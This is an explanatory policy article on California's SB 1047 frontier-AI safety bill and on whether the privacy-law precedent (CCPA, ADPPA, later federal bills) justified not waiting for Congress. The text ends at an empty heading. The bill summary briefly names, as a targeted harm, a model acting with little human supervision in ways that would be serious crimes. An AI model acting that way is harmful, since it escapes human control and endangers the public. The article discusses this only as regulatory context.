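# The federal privacy law precedent in the debate over SB 1047 and waiting for Congress

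## What was SB 1047, and what would waiting for Congress have meant?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Opponents said Congress should set the rules for such models. Supporters replied that Congress had never passed a comprehensive privacy law, one covering personal data across the whole economy, and that Californians had privacy rights because their state had not waited for Congress. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. As of December 2026, both sides still use the privacy example when they argue over whether federal law should override state AI laws.

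### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The final version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered versions of those models that a developer had spent more than $10 million to substantially train further. In March 2024, the journalist Eric He reported in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* that no model of that size was believed to exist yet.

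The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The definition covered other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

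Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. SB 1047 would also have required the developer to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill did not require a license or state approval to train or release a model.

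The shutdown duty, which critics called a "kill switch", covered training and copies that the developer controlled. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the U.S. House who opposed the bill, that a developer no longer had to be able to turn off a model once it had left the developer's possession, for instance through an open release.

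The duties in SB 1047's text do not depend on where a developer is located. According to Wiener, they applied to companies that did business in California, so a company could avoid them only by leaving the California market, not by moving its offices or training its models in another state. A developer trains a single model for all states, so duties attached to training would in practice have shaped the product that people used everywhere. That reach is a large part of why companies and members of Congress treated a state bill as a national matter.

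The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing for damages or a court order. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The bill gave members of the public no general right to sue, but an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could ask a court for an injunction.

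### From outline to veto

Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, his office described it as an "intent bill", a placeholder that California lawmakers use to collect reactions before they write the full text. The full text followed in February 2024 and was stricter than the final version in some respects. According to Eric He, it covered some models below the computing threshold if they had similar capabilities, required developers to certify their safety findings to the state's Department of Technology, and created a new division there to oversee them. By August, Wiener had dropped the division and tied coverage to computing power and cost.

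On August 28 the Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Wiener's office, gives 49 to 15.) The Senate gave its final approval the next day, by 29 to 9 according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. By then eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it. Fortune (2024) reported that they objected to the obligations the bill would put on companies making and using AI, so not everyone who opposed SB 1047 was arguing for waiting. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, chiefly because it sorted models by size and not by how people use them. He then convened a group of experts, and in 2025 the legislature used their recommendations to write a narrower successor, SB 53. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office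 presented SB 53 as the first state law to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models.

### What Congress can do to a state law

Under the U.S. Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress largely chooses how far preemption goes. It can set a federal *floor*, which lets states pass stronger rules, or a federal *ceiling*, which prevents them from doing so.

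Suppose Congress gives everyone the right to make a company delete their data, and puts a federal agency in charge of enforcing it. One state thinks the agency will be too slow and wants its residents to be able to sue a company that refuses. What those residents end up with depends on the design:

| What Congress does | Residents of that state | People in a state with no law of its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
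| Nothing | Deletion and a right to sue, if the state passes both | Neither |
| Sets a floor | Deletion and a right to sue | Deletion |
| Sets a ceiling | Deletion only | Deletion |
| Bans state laws and sets no standard | Neither | Neither |

The federal right is identical under the floor and the ceiling, so two people can both want "a national privacy law" and still strongly disagree about which kind, because one of them lives in a state that already offers more protection. The last row matters for AI because Congress has considered a moratorium, which would ban state AI laws or their enforcement for a set number of years. Real bills are usually more complicated than the table. They may set a ceiling on some subjects and a floor on others, with exceptions. Where Congress has not made its intention clear, courts have to decide whether the state law conflicts with the federal one.

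Congress can override a state law even when the state legislates first. In 2003 California passed a strict law against unsolicited commercial email, and before it took effect, Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which displaced most of it. Acting early can still change the politics, since people who have gained a right will resist losing it and companies that have paid to comply with one rule may not welcome another.

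SB 1047's drafters accounted for federal authority. One section said the act would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, which was already true under the Constitution. Other provisions deferred to the federal government by choice. State guidance to developers had to be consistent with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal bodies then working on AI testing, and the safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

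California would not have taken any power from Congress by acting first. Waiting would have meant relying on voluntary commitments in the meantime. The largest developers had made such commitments on safety testing to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and Wiener presented his bill as a way to make them enforceable. There was also little in Congress to wait for. In March 2024 Eric He judged it increasingly unlikely that Congress would pass anything before California took up the bill. When OpenAI (2024), the developer of ChatGPT, wrote to Wiener in August to oppose SB 1047, it listed three federal bills that it supported. By its description, one would back the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. The description included no requirement to test a model before release.

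### The privacy law that California did not wait for

Wiener told Lofgren that Congress had passed no data privacy legislation, and that California had stepped in on privacy as it had on social media and net neutrality. His claim about Congress was too broad. Congress had passed privacy laws for health records, financial institutions and young children's data online, but not a comprehensive one. A 2022 attempt, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), cleared a House committee but never reached a floor vote.

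California's law is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, or CCPA, the first comprehensive state privacy law in the country. The state acted without waiting for Congress in good part because Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. The campaign gathered enough signatures. California's legislature can rarely amend a law that voters have passed unless the measure itself allows it, so companies and lawmakers both had reason to prefer an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable bill before the ballot deadline. It did so in about a week, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on June 28, 2018.

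The act took effect in January 2020 and gives Californians three main rights over the personal information a business has collected about them. They can find out what it is and get a copy, have it deleted, and tell the business to stop selling it. The right to deletion has exceptions, such as data the business needs to complete a purchase or meet a legal duty. Like SB 1047, the act covers companies that do business in California wherever they are headquartered, and it exempts most small ones. Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches. Mactaggart's ballot measure would have let them sue much more widely, but he gave that up in the deal.

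In 2020 he went back to the voters with Proposition 24, which amended the CCPA. It added a right to correct inaccurate data and a right to limit the use of sensitive data such as health details or precise location, and it extended the opt-out to data that companies share for targeted advertising. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which writes rules under the act and enforces it alongside the attorney general. The proposition allowed the state legislature to amend the act only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy. That limit does not bind Congress, which could replace the whole act by an ordinary vote with a weaker federal law that states could not exceed.

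### Three positions on waiting

"Leaving it to Congress" covers at least three views, though people on both sides spoke of it as one. The privacy example bears on each differently.

One position is that only Congress should regulate the most advanced models. OpenAI came close to this when it wrote that such rules should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level". Its main reason was national security, because the agencies that understand biological or nuclear weapons are federal, and states would compete with them for scarce experts. It also warned of a "patchwork", the opponents' word for differing state laws that a national company must follow all at once. The privacy precedent is a weak reply to the national security argument. If California lacks the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, Congress's failure to pass a privacy law doesn't provide it.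 A defender of SB 1047 has to address the question of competence, perhaps by pointing out that the bill relied on federal guidance for this reason.

A softer view is that Congress should go first, with states filling in around a national standard. OpenAI came close to this near the end of its letter, writing that the federal government "should lead" and offering states a role on bias in hiring and on deepfakes. The privacy example is a strong objection to this view, because going second works only if Congress eventually acts, and Californians would have been waiting for it to act on privacy since before 2018.

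Wiener held that a federal law would be better but that a state may act in the meantime. "I would love to have one unified, federal law," he said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, but he added that Congress had not come close to passing one. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports that he gave OpenAI a similar answer in August, saying that ideally Congress would handle it but that he doubted it would. He and his more moderate opponents therefore agreed that a federal law was the best outcome, but disagreed about how likely it was and how much harm a state law might do before one passed.

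Governor Newsom was closer to Wiener on this point than his veto suggests. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the claim that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence.

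## Why has Congress not passed a comprehensive privacy law?

Congress came closest in 2022 with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), which never received a House floor vote, largely because California's leaders opposed it. Wiener cited Congress's failure to pass a privacy law in arguing for SB 1047, and California's part in that failure complicates his argument. But the ADPPA also faced an obstacle in the Senate that California had not created, and later bills stalled mostly for other reasons.

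### The bargain behind the ADPPA

Two disagreements had held up a federal law. Republicans and many companies wanted it to override state privacy laws. Many Democrats and consumer groups wanted people to be able to sue companies that violated it (a "private right of action"). Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, calls the solution a "grand bargain". Congress would override much of the states' comprehensive privacy law, and in return people everywhere would get strong protections and some right to sue. Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank, had helped outline such a trade in 2020.

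The talks started among the "four corners", the senior Democrat and senior Republican on each of the two committees responsible. Three of them reached a deal: Representatives Frank Pallone (D-NJ) and Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R-WA), and Senator Roger Wicker (R-MS). Senator Maria Cantwell (D-WA), who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, did not join them.

Their bill limited companies to collecting data that was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide what a customer asked for, or to serve a purpose listed in the bill. A flashlight app that did not need a user's location could not have justified collecting it by mentioning the practice in a privacy policy. The bill also restricted discriminatory uses of personal data and let people sue for actual damages over a range of violations.

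In return, states would have lost laws "covered by" the bill's provisions but kept their general consumer protection laws, civil rights laws and some other remedies. The bill also authorized the CPPA to enforce the federal law in California. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* called this an apparent attempt to appease the state and noted that Congress might lack the power to give a state agency that job.

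### The committee vote

On July 20, 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup Action Sheet* (2022). No comprehensive privacy bill had ever got that far in either chamber, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Two California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, voted no, according to Hendrix's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act Clears Committee* (2022).

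Earlier that day, the committee had voted 48 to 8 against an amendment from Eshoo that would have preserved any state law if "the protection such law affords any consumer is greater" than the ADPPA's. This would have made the bill a minimum standard for every state, not only for California. Brookings' late 2022 commentary *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* says only Californians voted for the amendment. But the Los Angeles Times counted just seven Californians voting on the bill itself, so at least one of the eight votes probably came from another state.

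Eshoo argued that states need flexibility to respond to new technology, and that Congress "has not demonstrated" that it can do so in time. Wiener made much the same argument two years later for SB 1047, which Eshoo opposed. In her statement on the vote, quoted by the law firm Fox Rothschild, Eshoo also objected that a loophole in the ADPPA could have let prosecutors obtain data about people seeking abortions. She accepted that the ADPPA would be an improvement for much of the country, but not for Californians.

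Her opponents said the amendment would destroy the deal. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, called it "a poison pill", and two Republicans, Fred Upton and Billy Long, said they would reconsider their support if the preemption terms changed. Another objection was practical. If a state had a broader right to deletion than the federal law but a narrower right to sue, someone would have to decide whether its protection was "greater". The Brookings commentary quotes Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who had applied a similar test to financial privacy and warned that it can be unmanageable.

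Some of the Californians who voted for the bill were not committed to it. Doris Matsui said she had voted yes only to keep the discussion going. But Jerry McNerney urged his colleagues to pass it because he doubted they would get another chance for a long time.

### How California helped to stop the bill

State officials had started lobbying before the vote. On July 19 Anthony Rendon, the Speaker of the California Assembly, wrote to Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the U.S. House and a San Francisco Democrat. In his letter, *Federal Preemption of California’s Landmark Privacy Law* (2022), he asked for a federal floor and pointed out that health and financial privacy laws already worked that way without disrupting services. Governor Newsom and Attorney General Rob Bonta also raised concerns.

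After the committee vote, the CPPA's board voted to oppose the ADPPA. It also told staff to oppose any federal privacy bill that would preempt Californians' rights under the CCPA, according to LaCasse's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. On August 15, the agency sent Pelosi a letter calling the ADPPA "a Trojan horse" that would nearly eliminate the agency's ability to protect Californians under state law. Alastair Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, also opposed the bill.

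The Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor. On September 1, Speaker Pelosi said in a statement that the ADPPA "does not guarantee the same essential consumer protections" as California's laws, and that states must be free to address rapid changes in technology. She promised to work with Pallone on a solution. McMorris Rodgers replied that California should not dictate the rules for the rest of the country, Duball reported in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act*.

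As a compromise, Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, suggested that states wait five or ten years before going beyond the federal law. The Brookings commentary proposed another compromise, giving federal regulators more power to update specific rules. Neither idea led to an agreement, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

The ADPPA would probably have passed the House. The committee vote was lopsided, and Kerry later wrote that influential California representatives had told him they were willing to defy Pelosi if the bill reached the floor. Its chances in the Senate are much harder to judge. Cantwell was holding out for further changes, and as chair she could have blocked it. The Brookings commentary describes her remaining differences with the bill's sponsors as small, but Nahra thought it faced an "uphill struggle" in the Senate whatever the House did. California's opposition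 prevented a House vote, but nobody knows whether the bill would otherwise have become law, because that depended on what Cantwell would have done next.

### Which law was stronger?

Pelosi's statement rested on the claim that Californians would lose protection. Three advocacy groups tested this by comparing 25 features of the two laws: the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They found the ADPPA stronger on 14, the two roughly equal on nine, and the CCPA stronger on two. Some of the main differences, as the Brookings commentary describes them, were these:

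| Subject | ADPPA | CCPA in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on collecting data | What a requested product or a purpose listed in the bill requires | What the company's own stated purposes require |
| Sensitive data | Strictly necessary uses only, and consent before sharing | A right to opt out of some uses and sharing |
| Discriminatory use of data | Restrictions across the economy | No provision |
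| Right to sue | A range of violations | Certain data breaches |
| Automated decisions | Companies assess their algorithms for risk | The CPPA writes rules on access and opting out |
| Updating the rules | Federal rules on specified subjects | Broad power for the CPPA to write rules |

All three groups had spoken in favor of the ADPPA, and a tally gives minor features the same weight as major ones. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from the privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove. Both preferred to leave room for state laws, which gave them a reason to side with California, but they still considered the ADPPA stronger.

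Ashkan Soltani, then the CPPA's executive director, disagreed. He told the Los Angeles Times that Californians would lose their right to opt out of having artificial intelligence build a profile of them from their data. California's law also let them delete inferences about themselves or stop a company from selling those inferences, for instance when location data suggested a visit to an abortion clinic. He said the country didn't have to choose between national protection and California's law, since Congress could set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The losses to Californians were real, but narrow compared with what the ADPPA would have added.

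California had a better argument about the future. The 25-feature comparison covered the CCPA and the ADPPA as they stood in 2022, but Eshoo and Rendon were concerned with what would happen later. Rendon asked who would protect Americans if technology changed, Congress could not agree and states had lost their power to act. That October, the CPPA proposed rules limiting companies to data uses that consumers would reasonably expect. The rules would have narrowed the largest gap between the CCPA and the ADPPA without a new statute, though the Brookings commentary warned that a court might find the agency lacked the authority to issue them.

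The ADPPA could have been stronger than the CCPA in 2022 but harder to strengthen later. California's leaders gave more weight to being able to strengthen the law later. Much of the resulting loss fell on people in the 45 states that had no comprehensive privacy law at the time.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

In 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California legislature, Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers agreed on the American Privacy Rights Act, a new version of the ADPPA. Cantwell's opposition had been a major obstacle in 2022, so her support should have improved the bill's chances. A House subcommittee approved it on May 23, and the full committee planned to vote on June 27.

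That vote never took place. Some Republicans objected to the bill's civil rights provision, so McMorris Rodgers removed it, and many Democrats and civil society groups then withdrew their support. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed the right to sue. House Republican leaders indicated they would not bring the bill to the floor.

Kerry's account of this failure barely mentions California. Preemption was still in dispute, and David Saunders, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), blames some of the failures on resistance from lawmakers in California and other states. But the bill had already lost the support it needed over civil rights and lawsuits. When SB 1047 reached its final votes two months later, Congress had failed to pass a privacy law twice in two years, for largely different reasons.

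### The SECURE Data Act

Republicans controlled both chambers after the 2024 election and tried to pass a privacy law without the Democrats. On April 21, 2026, John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the SECURE Data Act. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of some automated profiling. Companies would need consent to process sensitive data. They could collect other data if it was reasonably necessary for any purpose they had disclosed. This is much closer to the CCPA's approach in 2022 than to the ADPPA's.

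The SECURE Data Act's preemption is broader than the ADPPA's. No state could keep or enforce a law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", according to the text quoted in Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act*, while the ADPPA used the phrase "covered by". The Supreme Court has read "covering" clauses to displace a state law only when federal law substantially takes over its subject, but it has called "related to" clauses "deliberately expansive". The new bill also drops the right to sue and leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, who would first have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation.

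Democrats would therefore give up more than they would have in 2022 and get less in return. On lawsuits, the bill's drafters can respond that the framework most states have adopted also gives individuals no right to sue, as Zweifel-Keegan and Botero noted in *SECURE Data Act*.

At a House hearing on June 3, the subcommittee's Republican chair, Gus Bilirakis, said Americans' protection should not depend on which state they are in. Pallone called the preemption "sweeping" and said it would stop Californians from deleting their data from all data brokers in one step. Two Republicans had doubts about consent, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). One of them, Cliff Bentz of Oregon, said he often scrolls through online policies quickly and clicks "yes".

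EPIC opposed the SECURE Data Act even though it had accepted preemption before. In *Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald* (Fitzgerald, 2026), EPIC's deputy director told the subcommittee that the group had supported both earlier bills, despite disagreeing with their preemption terms, because their rules were largely stronger than state law. She called the SECURE Data Act worse than no federal law because it would replace state protections with weaker ones. The CPPA and 18 state attorneys general also opposed the bill.

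The bill was still in committee at the end of August. In late September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Social media and children's safety

Congress has come closer to agreement on protecting children online, but the House and Senate have backed different bills. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, combined with new privacy rules for minors, by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it. In 2026 the Senate approved COPPA 2.0, an update to the children's privacy law. On June 29 the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The KIDS Act would require platforms to have "reasonable policies"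 against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales.

The KIDS Act shows that House Republicans will sometimes accept a federal floor. The bill first cleared committee with only Republican votes, and Democrats complained that it would override too many state laws. Pallone then reached a deal with Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chair, that let states pass stronger laws. The deal did not resolve the House's disagreement with the Senate, where supporters of a new Kids Online Safety Act want a stricter "duty of care" to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Their bill cleared committee in early August, Campbell (2026) reported in *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*.

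At the start of September the Senate had still not taken up the KIDS Act. A House subcommittee had advanced another bill, which would require parental consent before platforms process the data of users under 16. The subcommittee had first removed a ban on social media accounts for that age group, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). These bills also expire in January unless both chambers pass the same text.

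### Was Congress incapable, or did California get in the way?

Congress has passed laws on specific technology problems. In April 2024 it passed a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the U.S. market. A year later it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. Congress has had much more trouble passing broad rules on how companies handle data or design their products.

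California's privacy law, the CCPA, can't explain all of that trouble. Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law before the CCPA either, even though the Obama administration had proposed a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The 2024 bill failed mainly because of disputes over civil rights and lawsuits. The dispute over the KIDS Act continued after the House had agreed to leave stronger state laws in place.

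There is good evidence, mostly from 2022, that California made a bargain harder. The ADPPA had overwhelming support from both parties in committee, where its only opponents were Californians, and a Speaker from California kept it off the floor. Kerry expects the problem to get worse, because 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws by June 2026 and their officials will not want to reduce their residents' rights. But he also notes that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was willing to support a preemptive federal law if it was at least as strong as his state's, which suggests that not every state would behave as California did.

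State laws later obstructed the bargain, but they probably also helped to create it. Companies gain little from overriding state law when there are few state laws to override. The technology industry widely supported the ADPPA, and skeptics told the Los Angeles Times that its aim was to block California's law before it took full effect. Without the CCPA, Republicans and companies would have had less reason to accept a right to sue in exchange for overriding state law.

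Whoever was to blame for them, the failures of 2022 and 2024 were a good reason in August 2024 to expect a long wait for Congress to act on AI. Their cause matters more for judging whether passing SB 1047 would itself have made a federal AI law less likely. California's privacy law seems to have made Congress more interested in acting but also made agreement harder, and it is unclear which effect was larger.

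## Does California's privacy law show that the state was right not to wait on AI?

The CCPA only partly shows that California was right not to wait on AI. It is good evidence that waiting for Congress can leave people without protection for years, but much weaker evidence that SB 1047 was the right law to pass in the meantime, and that was what most of the bill's opponents in Congress disputed. The two sides made nearly the whole argument in letters over two weeks in August 2024.

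### The letters of August 2024

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in an August 7 letter to Wiener that the science of AI safety was too immature to write into law (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that the bill relied on guidance and standardized tests that did not exist yet and neglected harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes. She also expected developers to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be liable for what other people did with them. She advised the legislature to put the bill aside for further study, but she did not ask California to wait for Congress.

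Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, dated August 11, also addressed the argument that California should wait for Congress, which she had not made. He wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks to share data", and that California had acted on privacy, social media and net neutrality. On the science, he cited detailed draft guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just issued. He said that a legislature that insisted on complete clarity would never pass anything.

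On August 15 Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They admitted that the request was "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists the signers, who included Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, the two members who had voted against the ADPPA in committee. Their main arguments, close to Lofgren's own, were that methods for managing AI risk were "still in their infancy" and that the bill would endanger California's economy for little gain in public safety.

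Nancy Pelosi joined them the next day, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Her office's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) pointed to a bipartisan House task force on AI and said that Congress was reviewing "if and what standards" it should legislate, which meant it had not yet decided whether to set any rules.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly on August 19. They repeated Lofgren's earlier objections about science and added that the state should defer to Congress on this subject, even though they had defended California's privacy laws from preemption.

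In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied to Pelosi and the eight House Democrats on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047. Gandhi repeated Wiener's list of subjects on which Congress had failed to act, and wrote that if the members thought a state law was inappropriate, they should write a federal one, which could override California's.

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on August 21 arguing for federal regulation. He replied the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), saying that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law and Californians would have "no protection whatsoever for their data". He also called the warning that companies would leave the state a "tired argument" that the industry had made about the privacy law too.

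### Had Congress done nothing since floppy disks?

Wiener's floppy disk line referred to major technology *legislation* when he wrote to Lofgren, but to major technology *regulation* in a statement four days later.

The first version is wrong. As Axios' *How Democrats' big plans for Big Tech shrank to tiny steps* (2022) reported, Congress passed a $280 billion package for chipmaking and science in 2022 and $65 billion for high-speed internet in 2021. But those laws mostly spend money. The second version fares better against the main federal laws that restrict what technology companies do:

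| Year | Law | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | Telecommunications Act | Rewrote the rules for telephone, cable and broadcasting companies |
| 1998 | Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) | Required parental consent to collect data online from children under 13 |
| 2003 | CAN-SPAM Act | Set rules for commercial email and displaced most state spam laws |
| 2018 | FOSTA-SESTA | Exposed websites to liability for facilitating sex trafficking |
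| 2024 | TikTok law | Forced a sale of the app or a ban |

Most new personal computers still had a floppy drive in 1998, so the two broadest laws fit Wiener's remark. The later ones each deal with a single problem or company. A writer for Technology Liberation Front (2020), a blog whose contributors mostly oppose technology regulation, similarly argued that Congress had "largely checked out" of substantive technology policy. Lofgren's counterexample was the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which she helped write. It led to NIST's framework for managing AI risks, but companies don't have to follow it.

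Congress has been slow even to update old laws. Senator Edward Markey wrote COPPA when he was in the House and has been trying to modernize it since 2011, according to The Washington Times (2026). The think tank AEI reported that lawmakers and witnesses at a House hearing in March 2026 largely agreed that the framework of the 1996 act was outdated.

Wiener's pessimism about Congress has held up on AI as well. He won Pelosi's House seat in November 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). Hours later, he said he had hoped Congress would act decisively on AI before the end of the year, but that this did not appear to be happening. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he was only "cautiously optimistic" that Congress could rein in AI, partly because of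 its record on the technology industry.

Congress's record on privacy is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't prove that a state will do better by acting. In September 2023, a federal judge blocked one of Wiener's own examples, California's 2022 law on how online services treat children, on free speech grounds before it took effect.

### Would Californians have had "no protection whatsoever"?

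Taken literally, this is false. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Protection and Privacy Law* (2022) lists 11 federal laws that protect personal data in some way, including laws on medical records, credit reports and video rentals. The broadest is the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission has used it in hundreds of cases over companies' handling of data.

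But the gaps between these laws are large. Suppose an online shop sells its customers' purchase histories to a data broker. If the shop had promised not to, the FTC could treat the sale as deceptive. If it had made no promise, the FTC would usually have little to enforce, and even after a violation it generally could not fine a first offender. The customer would have no general federal right to see the data, delete it or stop the sale. A Californian has all three rights under the CCPA, if the shop is large enough for the act to cover it. Fitzgerald and Bernstein (2023), in *Full of Holes*, call the gaps in federal law "massive", and Wiener would have been justified in saying the same.

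His claim also assumes that Congress would have stayed inactive if California had never passed the CCPA, which may be wrong. Pelosi kept the ADPPA off the House floor in 2022 mainly to defend the state's law. Without that law, the bill would probably have passed the House, and if the Senate had passed it too, Californians would have had a law stronger than the CCPA on most points.

But this scenario requires other states to have passed privacy laws, since companies would have had little reason to accept the ADPPA if there were no state laws to escape. Even in the best case, the ADPPA could hardly have taken effect before 2023, three years after the CCPA did. If California had waited, its residents would most plausibly have gone without general privacy rights for at least those three years, and would probably still lack them.

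California's legislature also deserves less credit than the comparison with Congress suggests. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart told Government Technology that he doubted any legislature, state or federal, could pass a meaningful privacy law, because technology companies could spend so much money against it. California's legislature passed one within weeks because his ballot measure threatened companies with rules they disliked even more. There is no national ballot measure that could put the same pressure on Congress.

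### Did companies leave because of the privacy law?

In 2018 the trade group TechNet warned that Mactaggart's ballot measure would "send companies to competing states and countries", KQED reported. That measure had a much wider right to sue than the compromise that became the CCPA, so TechNet's exact prediction was never tested.

There is no sign that the CCPA drove companies out. In his veto message, more than four years after the act took effect, Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. Oracle moved its headquarters to Texas in 2020 and Tesla followed in 2021, but neither blamed the privacy law. Newsom's count rules out the collapse that the strongest warnings implied, though it doesn't show how many companies California would have had without the CCPA.

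However, companies staying in California is poor evidence that the law was cheap to follow. The CCPA applies wherever a company is based, so moving away would have saved nothing even if the law was expensive. Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, which had pressed for changes to SB 1047, provided better evidence about that bill's cost. It told Newsom that the amended version likely presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", as Andrews reported in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

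Lofgren also raised the possibility that companies would stay put but "simply not release models in California". She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. The CCPA can't show whether this would happen with AI, since few companies would give up their Californian customers to avoid handling deletion requests. Wiener answered that no large developer would abandon the world's fifth-largest economy. His argument is persuasive for a product people pay for, but less persuasive for an open model that a company gives away, because the company loses less by withholding it.

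### The opponents' best answer

The privacy example works well against the view that states should never legislate on technology, but Lofgren and Eshoo did not hold that view. They wrote that they had "acted vigorously" to protect California's privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act, against strong opposition from industry and from some in Congress. They argued that state legislatures should defer on subjects where the federal interest is large enough, and that SB 1047 dealt with such a subject.

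Those who wanted to leave AI regulation to the federal government argued that if California restricted the release of a dangerous open model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could still download it. To prevent AI-assisted weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them. They also argued that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that a mistake by one state could end that lead. Because AI crosses borders, they said, only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries.

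Besides its argument about scarce federal experts, OpenAI (2024) noted that the federal government had already signed international declarations on AI safety at Bletchley and Seoul. The choice between open and closed models also involves export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. OpenAI compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which are regulated mainly by the federal government.

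### How different are the two cases?

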